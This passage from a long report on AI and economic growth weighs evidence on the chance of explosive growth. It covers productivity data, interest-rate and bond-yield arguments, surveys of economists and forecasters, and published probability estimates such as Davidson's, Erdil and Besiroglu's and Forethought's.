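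It is also unclear how much of the 2025 gain came from AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of American work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI raised output by a third in each of those additional hours, roughly the gain in the better trials, productivity would have risen by about 0.5%, compared with the 1.3-point gain to be explained. AI's contribution for all of 2025 could be larger, since the increase in hours covers less than a full year. But most of this use consisted of separate small tasks, so a gain of a third for the whole hour is a generous assumption.

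The falling labour share is also ambiguous evidence. Nordhaus's model predicts it, but the decline began decades before generative AI, and he notes that housing and measurement problems may account for much of the rise in capital's share. The falling income share of computers, which Jones interprets as a sign of weak links, is evidence against the model.

Investment has changed the most. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. In their model, a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold would justify the spending. They then assume a two-year window with a 50% chance each year of another boom of that size, which makes at least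 one about 75% likely if the years are independent. These figures describe conditions that would justify the spending, but the managers could be wrong to expect them. The figures also cover only the AI sector, not the whole economy.

### Why expected growth or extinction should raise interest rates

Share prices are a poor guide to expected growth. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) points out that AI companies could become very profitable by doing people's work at slightly lower cost, without much effect on economic growth. Safe government bonds are a better guide because their payments do not depend on which companies succeed.

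The argument starts with growth. People who expect to be much richer in the future gain little from an extra dollar then, so they prefer to spend more now. Not everyone can borrow at once, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises until enough people are willing to lend. In the standard model,

i ≈ d + γ × g

where i is the real interest rate, d is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value when consumption rises by 1%. If d is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

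The second step adds the risk of extinction. Savings are worth nothing to people who do not live to spend them. If everyone faces a yearly probability p of dying in a catastrophe, lenders require that much more interest:

i ≈ d + γ × g + p

The prospect of advanced AI should raise interest rates whether investors expect it to make them rich or to kill them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* and observed that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect available information.) They concluded that either advanced AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will arrive. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the theory and finds, in a comparison of countries, that real rates tend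 to be higher where growth, or expected growth, is higher.

### How much low rates rule out

Low interest rates are much stronger evidence against near-certain transformation by AI than against a modest chance of it. The payment from a bond that pays only once, in thirty years, is worth almost nothing to its owner if AI has by then caused extinction or extreme abundance. If P is the probability of either outcome by that date, investors will pay only 1 − P times what they otherwise would for the bond, which raises its yearly yield by −ln(1 − P)/30.

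| Probability of extinction or extreme abundance within 30 years | Extra yearly yield on the bond |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

The 7.7 points in the last row would be obvious, but the 0.35 points in the first would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of inflation, government borrowing and central bank policy. An investor can therefore believe there is a one-in-ten chance of explosive growth by the 2050s and still hold long-term bonds at rates close to today's without contradiction.

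### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Investors may be wrong. Few specialise in AI, and a fund that bets on higher long-term rates may lose money for years before other investors change their minds, if they ever do. A bet that pays off only after extinction or extreme abundance is also worthless to the investor. However, a one-percentage-point rise in yields cuts the price of the bond above by about a quarter, so a trader can profit as soon as enough other investors come to expect higher rates, before AI has either effect. The chance of this profit makes a large and obvious mispricing hard to sustain, but does much less to correct a small one.

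Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the form growth takes. If growth means three times as many of today's goods, an extra dollar will be worth less to people in the future, as the formula assumes. But growth may also bring new kinds of goods. Someone who expects an expensive treatment in 2045 that adds twenty healthy years has a reason to save more now, which would lower interest rates.

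Andrews and Farboodi note that news can raise expected growth and still reduce yields if it makes the future uncertain enough. For example, an office worker who thinks AI will probably make the country rich, but that she may lose her job to it, could reasonably save more.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives a further reason why expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates. In its model, automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand. When the model uses forecasts of AI timelines, this competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Actual rates in rich countries are far below 10%, so either most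 investors do not believe those forecasts, or they do not behave like the households in the model.

### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi test the argument using changes in yields, so they do not need to know what rates would be without AI. They examined US Treasury yields around releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell rather than rose, by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and were still lower fifteen trading days later. Inflation-protected and corporate bonds behaved similarly. In their simplest model, the average release led investors to lower their estimate of the yearly probability of extinction or extreme abundance by 0.132 percentage points, or their expected growth by 0.132/γ points, or some of both. Extinction and abundance cannot be distinguished using bond yields, because both make future payments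 worthless.

These effects are too large to take literally. If the declines at all fifteen events were permanent, they would add up to 2 percentage points. To explain that, investors would have had to put the yearly probability at 2% or more at the start of 2023, which is about 45% over thirty years, or cut their growth forecast by 2 points (with γ at 1), leaving almost no growth. Other news probably explains much of the fall. The windows of fifteen trading days on each side of the listed releases cover about two thirds of the two years, and three of the releases came in November and early December 2023, when yields were dropping because investors had begun to expect central banks to cut rates. The statistical tests also assume that release dates are as good as random, which is hard to verify with so few events. Andrews and Farboodi accept that other explanations are possible.

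### Why quiet data are weak evidence

Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to a path like the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, with growth of 15% a year by 2030. In 2026 the data turn out muted. Because the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues diverge almost entirely after 2027, muted data were likely in either case. Say they had an 80% probability on the extreme path and 90% otherwise. The updated probability is

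(0.10 × 0.80)/(0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.08/0.89 ≈ 9%

The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so it would take about six independent observations of this kind to halve the original 10% probability. Quarterly figures are not independent, because whatever keeps AI's effect small in one quarter usually persists into the next.

An observation that is common on one path and rare on the other would change the probability far more. The table compares the muted data with two consecutive years of productivity growth above 5% before the end of 2030. The probabilities are again invented.

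| Observation | Probability on the extreme path | Probability otherwise | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted data in 2026 | 80% | 90% | 9% |
| Two years above 5% by 2030 | 60% | 1% | 87% |
| No such two years by 2030 | 40% | 99% | 4% |

The absence of fast growth by 2030 would therefore be much stronger evidence than its absence today, but only against paths with that timetable. Another decade of 2% growth would give someone who expects an acceleration to begin around 2040 little reason to change her mind.

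Several indicators moving together would be more informative than any one alone. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise interest rates, the ratio of capital to output and the share of information capital without raising productivity. But it could not easily produce years of rapid TFP growth in construction, hospitals and other industries that mainly buy computers rather than make them. Nordhaus's sixth test, which he added to check for measurement errors, may therefore be the most useful of the six.

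## Surveys of economists and forecasters

Surveys record people's expectations directly, whereas inferring investors' expectations from bond yields requires a model. In the most detailed survey on AI and growth, economists expect AI to advance a great deal by 2030 and the American economy to keep growing at about its recent rate.

### Who answered

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Of the AI specialists, 27 work at AI companies and 25 work on AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations.

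Of the 69 economists, 43 study growth and technology, 24 study AI, and only 2 came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Experts received $100 an hour for the survey, which took eight hours on average, but only 147 of the 4,866 invited, about 3%, completed it. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and region. But people willing to spend a working day on the subject may think differently about it from those who declined, and weighting cannot correct for that.

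### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents estimated the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. The table combines wording from the paper and from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Semi-autonomous laboratories make rapid advances, for example in solar cells | Autonomous researchers do years of work in months or days |
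| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take a person five days | Surpasses all freelance software engineers |
| Other mental work | Tops up an online grocery order | Writes high-quality novels and manages complex business roles | Surpasses paralegals and clerks, and runs a business like a competent chief executive |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory in the world |

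A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. A scenario could come true even if regulation or habit kept firms from adopting the technology.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical (45% slow, 13% rapid), while the public spread its answers more evenly (41% slow, 41% moderate, 18% rapid). AI specialists put 62% on moderate or rapid progress, almost the same as the economists' 61%. The economists disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. For the rapid scenario, a quarter gave 7% or less, and another quarter gave 20% or more.

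### Growth forecasts

Respondents then forecast growth in total GDP, averaged over five years, first without any assumption about AI and then for each scenario. The table shows the median answer in each group.

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2045–2049, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, if rapid | 80% range for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
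| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% annual growth is close to the average of about 2.4% from 2021 to 2025, but it still suggests that AI will raise growth, because most official and private forecasters expect a slowdown. Eight of the nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare with theirs put growth at around 2% in the late 2020s, and the two that reach the late 2040s put it at 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists expect growth by mid-century to be roughly a percentage point higher than in those two forecasts. Rapid AI progress would add about another point, making the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast.

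Economists also disagree with one another, and more so about the rapid scenario. The middle half of their forecasts ranges from 2.0% to 3.0% overall for 2025–2029 and from 2.9% to 4.5% under rapid progress.

The survey does not measure the probability of explosive growth because respondents gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The typical economist's 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress was 7%, but an economist who saw a 9% chance of growth above 30% in that scenario could have given the same three numbers. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the answers into one distribution, although some AI specialists had forecast far more.

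### What the economists disagree about

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a summary that says only 5.2% of the variance is between scenarios and attributes that part to disagreement about AI capabilities. In the paper's breakdown, such disagreement accounts for much less than 5.2%.

Karger and colleagues imagine drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, and then a growth rate from the range that economist considers possible. The variance of the resulting growth rate has four sources.

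| Source of variance in growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

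The quoted 5.2% combines the last two rows, and nearly all of it reflects individual economists' uncertainty about what AI will be able to do. Disagreement among economists about capabilities accounts for 0.3%, compared with 16% to 19% for disagreement about how those capabilities would affect growth. Karger and colleagues conclude that the dispute is mainly about economics, whereas Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, had argued in 2025 that it was mainly about how fast AI would progress.

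Their conclusion depends on the economists expecting rapid AI progress to have a small effect on growth. The figures above imply that they expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise, so raising the probability of rapid progress from 7% to 20% would barely change their forecasts. If they all expected rapid progress to bring growth of 15% a year, the same differences in probability would create about three times as much variance as their present disagreement about effects. Cunningham's description could therefore still fit a debate among people who think capable AI would transform the economy.

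The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about effects. Judging from the median forecasts (2.0% and 2.6%), this accounts for about 2 of the 16 points. Respondents may also have read the scenarios differently. Karger and colleagues found that those who departed from the scenarios' wording mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robots.

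### Comparison with the growth models

In the rapid-progress scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks at the same cost or less. Growth models with weaker assumptions predict much faster growth.

| Forecast or model | What AI can do or does | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, rapid scenario | Surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 | 3.3% in the late 2020s, 3.5% in the late 2040s |
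| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Performs almost half of cognitive work by 2030, without rapid progress in robots | 15% in 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer run | Machines improve as fast everywhere as in the computer industry | Above 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 (per person) |
| Davidson and colleagues | Does all software research and 5% of other research | Singularity within six years |

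Some models are closer to the survey. In the earlier example of an economy where machines do all the work and land earns 5% of income, growth starts at 4.5% a year, near the AI specialists' 5.3%, and passes 10% only after about fifty years. But technology in that example improves at a constant rate, while in the rapid scenario machines do years of research in months. A forecaster who takes that part of the scenario literally needs a reason why faster research would not speed up growth.

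In their written explanations of what could limit growth, the economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, the years it takes to build data centres, trade wars and an ageing population. Some thought that rapid progress could reduce GDP by causing unrest or leading large numbers of people to leave the workforce.

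Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect on growth by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect little by 2050, because it delays the gains without removing them. Economists expect growth under rapid progress to rise only from 3.3% to 3.5% between the two periods, although they also expect generative AI to assist 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. The AI specialists' forecast, which rises from 3.7% to 5.3%, looks more consistent with delayed gains.

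The weak-link explanation fits the economists' forecasts better. They expect care and service workers to grow from 46% to 57% of the labour force by 2050 under rapid progress, as would happen if people moved into tasks that machines had not taken over. The 25% gain in GDP they forecast is also close to the 19% that Jones's weak-link calculation gives for free cognitive work. This explanation assumes that robots lag behind cognitive AI, and some respondents reinterpreted the scenario that way.

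The less flattering explanation is anchoring, in which a familiar number pulls an estimate towards it. Karger and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. Several economists also rejected double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it, but that would also be true just before the first one did. Another panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts.

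Some answers suggest that anchoring is not the whole explanation. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, a level last seen before women entered paid work in large numbers. Their pooled forecasts give about a 14% chance that it falls below 45%. They were evidently willing to depart from recent history on jobs, but less willing on growth. Hiding the historical chart from a random half of respondents would show how much it affects their forecasts.

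How a survey asks its questions may matter as much. When Korinek and colleagues put the median answers from their survey of American adults into their model, GDP came out about 8% higher by 2030. Karger and colleagues asked American adults to forecast GDP growth directly and got 2.4% a year, about the current rate. Either people don't consider what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or the model leaves out obstacles that they allow for when they think about the whole economy.

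### Other surveys and the forecasts of AI leaders

Other surveys of economists sound more optimistic but are much less precise. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* (2025) asked a panel of American economists whether AI would substantially raise growth in income per person over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed.

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, which Búsqueda reprinted in Spanish as *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*. Fifty-four percent expected AI to bring significant economic gains to many or nearly all G20 countries over the next decade, and most expected no large or lasting rise in unemployment. The article gives no growth rate, and significant gains need not mean faster growth than in the past. The World Bank expects world productivity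 growth of about 0.8% a year this decade, down from 1.4% in the 2000s, so a gain of half a percentage point would not restore the earlier rate.

The answers about jobs depend on the panel and the wording. IT-Online reported a survey of chief economists in which 57% expected AI to cause net job losses over ten years. *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (ABC News, 2026) reports that hundreds of economists called for immediate action on the issue in July 2026. Someone who expects growth of 2.5% can still support such a call, because a one-in-seven chance of the rapid scenario may be enough to justify preparing for it.

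The heads of AI companies forecast far larger disruption than economists do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear while wealth grew at an unprecedented rate. Even under rapid progress, the median economist expects unemployment of only 6% in 2030, and the AI specialists expect 8% by 2050. Executives see unreleased systems before anyone else, which is a reason to listen to them about capabilities. But they also sell those systems, and they know no more than economists about how hospitals or building firms adopt technology.

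In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on automated AI research. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises the paper, a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more, which might compress years of AI progress into months. Hinton and his co-authors describe the evidence as preliminary. They also accept, according to the Greek technology news site InfoCom, that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

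Their argument concerns the speed of AI progress, so it affects the 14% but not the 3.5%. An economist persuaded by it might raise the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, as the survey implies, her growth forecast would rise by less than 0.4 points. If rapid progress instead means growth of 15% a year, her forecast would rise by about 4.5 points.

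### Forecasters' record

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI systems would do on tests. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

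The new survey may contain a similar error. Economists gave a 39% probability to its slow scenario, in which AI completes half of one-day freelance software jobs at the end of 2030. According to GovAI, OpenAI reported by September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. This is the company's claim about its own work, and slow progress in robots could still make the slow scenario the best overall match. But 39% already looks too high for software alone.

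Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on mathematics tests, but predictions about jobs can overestimate AI's effects, as Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists did. Growth depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do, so the underestimates on mathematics do not show that economists are also underestimating growth.

A good general forecasting record does not settle whose growth forecasts to trust either. Superforecasters earned their title on large numbers of questions that had answers within a few years, and their accuracy persisted from one year to the next. Forecasters cannot get such practice at predicting a break in long-run growth. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 1% chance by 2050 and another gives it 10%. If nothing happens, the result favours the first by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. It would take about 24 uneventful periods of that length, nearly six centuries,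 to favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1.

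## Published probabilities of explosive growth and how they were built

Surveys show what forecasters expect but little of their reasoning. A few researchers have published probabilities of explosive growth together with the judgements behind them, so readers can replace any judgement they reject and recalculate the probability. However, these probabilities are for different events, so two researchers with the same beliefs could publish different numbers.

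### Davidson's chain of judgements

In the main text of his 2021 report, Davidson gives a probability of more than 10% that world output will grow by over 30% a year at some point this century. He gets this lower bound by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. His best estimate, in an appendix, is about 30%, but for a stricter event, in which world output per person grows by over 30% a year for more than ten years. Ten years of growth at 30% would make output per person about fourteen times as high.

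Davidson's calculation starts with the probability that a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top-quality person could do working remotely, will exist by 2080. He chooses 2080 because he thinks growth might need a few decades to build up. He gives 70% of the weight to his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when the computing power needed for human-level AI will become affordable. Cotra's best guess is about 70% by 2080, but Davidson reads her framework more cautiously and uses 50%. He splits the remaining weight equally between a survey of AI experts (45%) and his own earlier estimate from historical analogies (15%). The weighted average is 44%, which he rounds to 45%.

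Next he asks whether robots that can replace any worker at lower cost would cause explosive growth if no unforeseen bottleneck prevented it. He starts at 80%, the weight he gives to theories in which growth comes from new ideas. He raises this to 90% because several rival theories also predict explosive growth, then lowers it to 80% because every model might fail in an economy so unlike the ones economists have studied. He also allows a 25% chance of an unforeseen bottleneck, though he says he did very little research on this.

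The table multiplies out his judgements for all four of his growth ranges, which refer to world output per person.

| Path | Above 30% a year | 5–30% | 1.5–5% | Below 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives and nothing stops the explosion | 27% | – | – | – |
| AI arrives, but a bottleneck stops it | – | 7% | 2% | – |
| AI arrives, but has no tendency to cause one | – | – | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| AI does not arrive in time | 1% | – | 19% | 35% |
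| Total | 28% | 7% | 25% | 40% |

Davidson therefore considers a slowdown the most probable outcome. He expects that without advanced AI, slower population growth will slow growth in the number of researchers, and so in income. Open Philanthropy's summary of his work gives a probability of at least 25% that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years, or growing about 1.4% a year.

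He calls the individual probabilities "not at all robust" and says that on another day his 30% might be 15% or 60%. Using only his historical analogies for the arrival of AI would lower the total in the table to 11%. Using Cotra's best guess, and the 75% he says he would have given the later steps if he hadn't broken them down, would raise it to 53%. He told Vox that some people start from the view that accelerating growth is crazy, and others from the view that it has happened throughout history.

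Davidson's 45% chance of a virtual worker by 2080 is also the oldest part of the estimate. He published it in June 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Someone who now puts that chance at 80% and keeps his other numbers would get a 48% probability of explosive growth. His later work, including the network model of research sectors, concerns what happens after automation, so it bears on the 60% probability he gives to explosive growth if the AI arrives.

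Davidson also made a statistical projection that does not explicitly model AI. Whenever world output grows by 60%, his program multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from past changes, with recent changes more likely to be drawn. Explosive growth begins by 2093 in half the runs and never begins in 15% of them. Roodman's model, fitted to the same history, gives a median of 2043. The dates differ by fifty years mainly because Roodman's model treats the slow growth of recent decades as a temporary deviation, while Davidson's treats it as the new starting point. Davidson does not take the precise dates seriously, and his projection ignores that higher output no longer leads to more people.

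### Nine objections and their verdicts

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count growth as explosive if world output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in even one year, whereas Davidson's best estimate requires more than ten such years. They conclude that if AI becomes able to do most or all economic tasks, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which on their scale means a probability between 33% and 66%.

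They describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but it includes the 55% chance that the AI does not arrive in time. His conditional estimate is about 60%, which is within their range. Their introduction also gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen. If explosive growth has a 50% chance given automation, a joint probability of 50% would require automation to be certain.

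One of their arguments for explosive growth does not depend on new ideas. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the hardware for one artificial worker would cost about $15,000. With a saving rate of 20%, investment in such workers and their equipment would make the economy grow by about 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assume, which is within the range of published estimates, growth would be only about 6%. But the price of computing power has been halving about every two and a half years, and ten years at that pace would more than offset the difference. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that equipment wears out slowly compared with the growth rate.

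They then consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely (10–33%) | The gains from AI are huge, and cheaper training makes bans harder to enforce |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Unlikely | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold |
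| Automation is too gradual | Unlikely | The last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable to use widely | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors in output figures have been small |
| Research proves harder than expected | Very unlikely (1–10%) | Artificial workers raise output even without new ideas |
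| Customers prefer human work | Very unlikely | The other goods would still become vastly cheaper |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics limits output | Very unlikely | The limits are far away |

The economist Benjamin Jones had brought up regulation in his *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report. Erdil and Besiroglu compare regulation to nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took both abroad.

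If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them applied would be 24% using the midpoint of each objection's probability range, and between 9% and 57% using the ends of the ranges. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated. For example, if large numbers of capable AI systems are good at solving problems, they will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once. If the objections overlapped completely, only the most probable one would matter, and the chance of avoiding all of them would be 67% to 90%. Erdil and Besiroglu's final range lies between these two cases. They call any probability below 20% unreasonably low, but they do not estimate the correlation that would justify this.

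The individual verdicts also depend on earlier choices. For resource shortages, they note that growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since farming began, and that one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. From this, a version of Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth accelerates another tenfold. The version used earlier in this report gives 64% from the same evidence. They lowered their 40% to "unlikely" after looking at land, energy and equipment directly.

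Their answer to the objection about human work relies on an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. At that value, if people insist on human work for 10% of tasks and machines make everything else almost free, output can rise about 2,000-fold. At 0.3, which is both the corrected average from Gechert and colleagues and the baseline of Jones and Tonetti, output can rise only 27-fold. That would still allow twelve years of growth at 30%, but spread evenly over 40 years, about the slowest transition that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, it would mean growth of less than 9% a year.

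### Forethought's three feedback loops

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the chance that AI progress would speed up once AI does all the work of improving AI. It considers three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. Each loop accelerates if a parameter, r, is above 1 for that loop, and the values of r add up when loops run together.

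| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | About 50% |
| Chip design | About 4, before a cut for physical limits | About 65% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | About 80% |
| Software and chip design together | Sum of the two | About 75% |
| All three together | Sum of the three | About 90% |

For chip design, Forethought starts from an r of about 5 when all research inputs grow together. It lowers this to 3 because researchers' work is only about 60% of those inputs, then doubles it to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI. It then lowers the figure to 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and lowers it further because experts think today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. For chip production, Forethought argues that doubling the number of robots doubles the number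 they can build, so any improvement in robot technology pushes r above 1 unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

The probabilities are judgements based partly on r, and r alone would give higher ones. If r for chip design had a median of 4 and were as uncertain as r for software, it would have about a 98% chance of exceeding 1. The 65% must therefore reflect the additional cut for physical limits and other, unquantified doubts. For software, the estimates of r discussed earlier fall on both sides of 1, and Eth and Davidson's review gives a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for the computing power that experiments need. That range is centred on 1, which implies a 50% chance that r exceeds 1.

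The combined probabilities imply that the loops tend to succeed or fail together. If software and chip design were independent, the chance that at least one of them accelerated would be 82%, and adding their values of r could only raise it, but Forethought's estimate is 75%. Forethought explains that this correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than independent estimates would suggest. For example, all three loops would be weak if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

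These are probabilities that progress accelerates, not that economic growth becomes explosive. They assume that AI has already automated the research and that regulation and culture do not get in the way. Forethought says its probabilities would be lower without these assumptions. Progress counts as accelerating if each improvement in capability arrives sooner than the last, which can happen at a modest speed. The 80% for chip production comes closest to a claim about the economy, because that loop includes robots and factories.

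### Projections for climate policy

Climate economists also need growth forecasts to 2100 and beyond, and they have worked harder than most to attach probabilities to them. They use these forecasts, among other things, to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the value in today's money of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. That damage depends on how large and how rich the future economy is. The first official US estimate used five scenarios chosen by judgement.

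Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, replace such scenarios with a statistical model of income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They remove fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, which reduces a country's full 118-year record to 17 numbers. In the model, each country's income follows a common global trend plus its own deviation, which can last for generations. The trend's growth rate can also change for long periods. They take the past century as a useful starting point for projecting the next.

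*An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022, the journal version) still shows very wide uncertainty in its 100-year projections. Even small differences in annual growth compound over that time, so income rises 2.7-fold in a century at 1% a year and 19-fold at 3%.

Even this wide range excludes explosive growth. Davidson explains that growth in such models varies around a fixed long-run average, so they would project a constant average even if fitted to clearly accelerating data. He suggests adding a parameter that lets the growth rate rise or fall as the economy expands. He suspects that the data since 1900 would then imply a small probability of explosive growth, but a larger one than current models allow.

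Experts could in principle allow for a break in trend without any change to a model. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus (2018) asked experts nominated by a panel of peers to forecast the average growth of world income per person up to 2100. The combined forecasts fit a normal distribution with a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 points. No expert gave a 90th percentile above 6% a year.

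Davidson notes that growth of 30% would be more than 25 standard deviations above forecasts like these. This comparison overstates how unlikely explosive growth is under the forecasts, because they are for average growth over many decades. If growth stayed at 2% for 70 years and then ran at 30% for ten, the average would be about 5.1% a year. That is 2.75 standard deviations above the experts' mean, and their distribution implies a probability of about 0.3% for growth that high, which is still a hundredth of Davidson's estimate.

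The experts may not have considered explosive growth. The survey gave them growth rates for 1900–2000 but no information about the longer record or AI, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Their percentiles are also compatible with a probability of explosive growth just below 10%, as are those in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Davidson still considers their answers the strongest evidence against explosive growth from this kind of forecasting, because people can anticipate a break in the trend that a model fitted to the past century would miss.

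### Drawing parameters at random

Davidson's and Forethought's probabilities are judgements, but researchers can also estimate probabilities by simulation. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, runs its model of AI progress many times, each time drawing the uncertain parameters at random from ranges it considers plausible. The probability it gives an outcome is the share of runs in which that outcome occurs.

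A one-parameter example shows what determines such a result. Suppose progress accelerates if r is above 1, and the uncertainty about r follows a lognormal distribution, so that r is as likely to be below half its median as above twice its median. The last column shows the result with 50% weight on a rival model in which a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, prevents acceleration whatever r is.

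| Median of r | 90% range | Chance that r is above 1 | With half the weight on the bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.4 | 67% | 33% |
| 1.2 | 0.3 to 4.8 | 59% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 to 1.8 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 to 3.6 | 45% | 23% |

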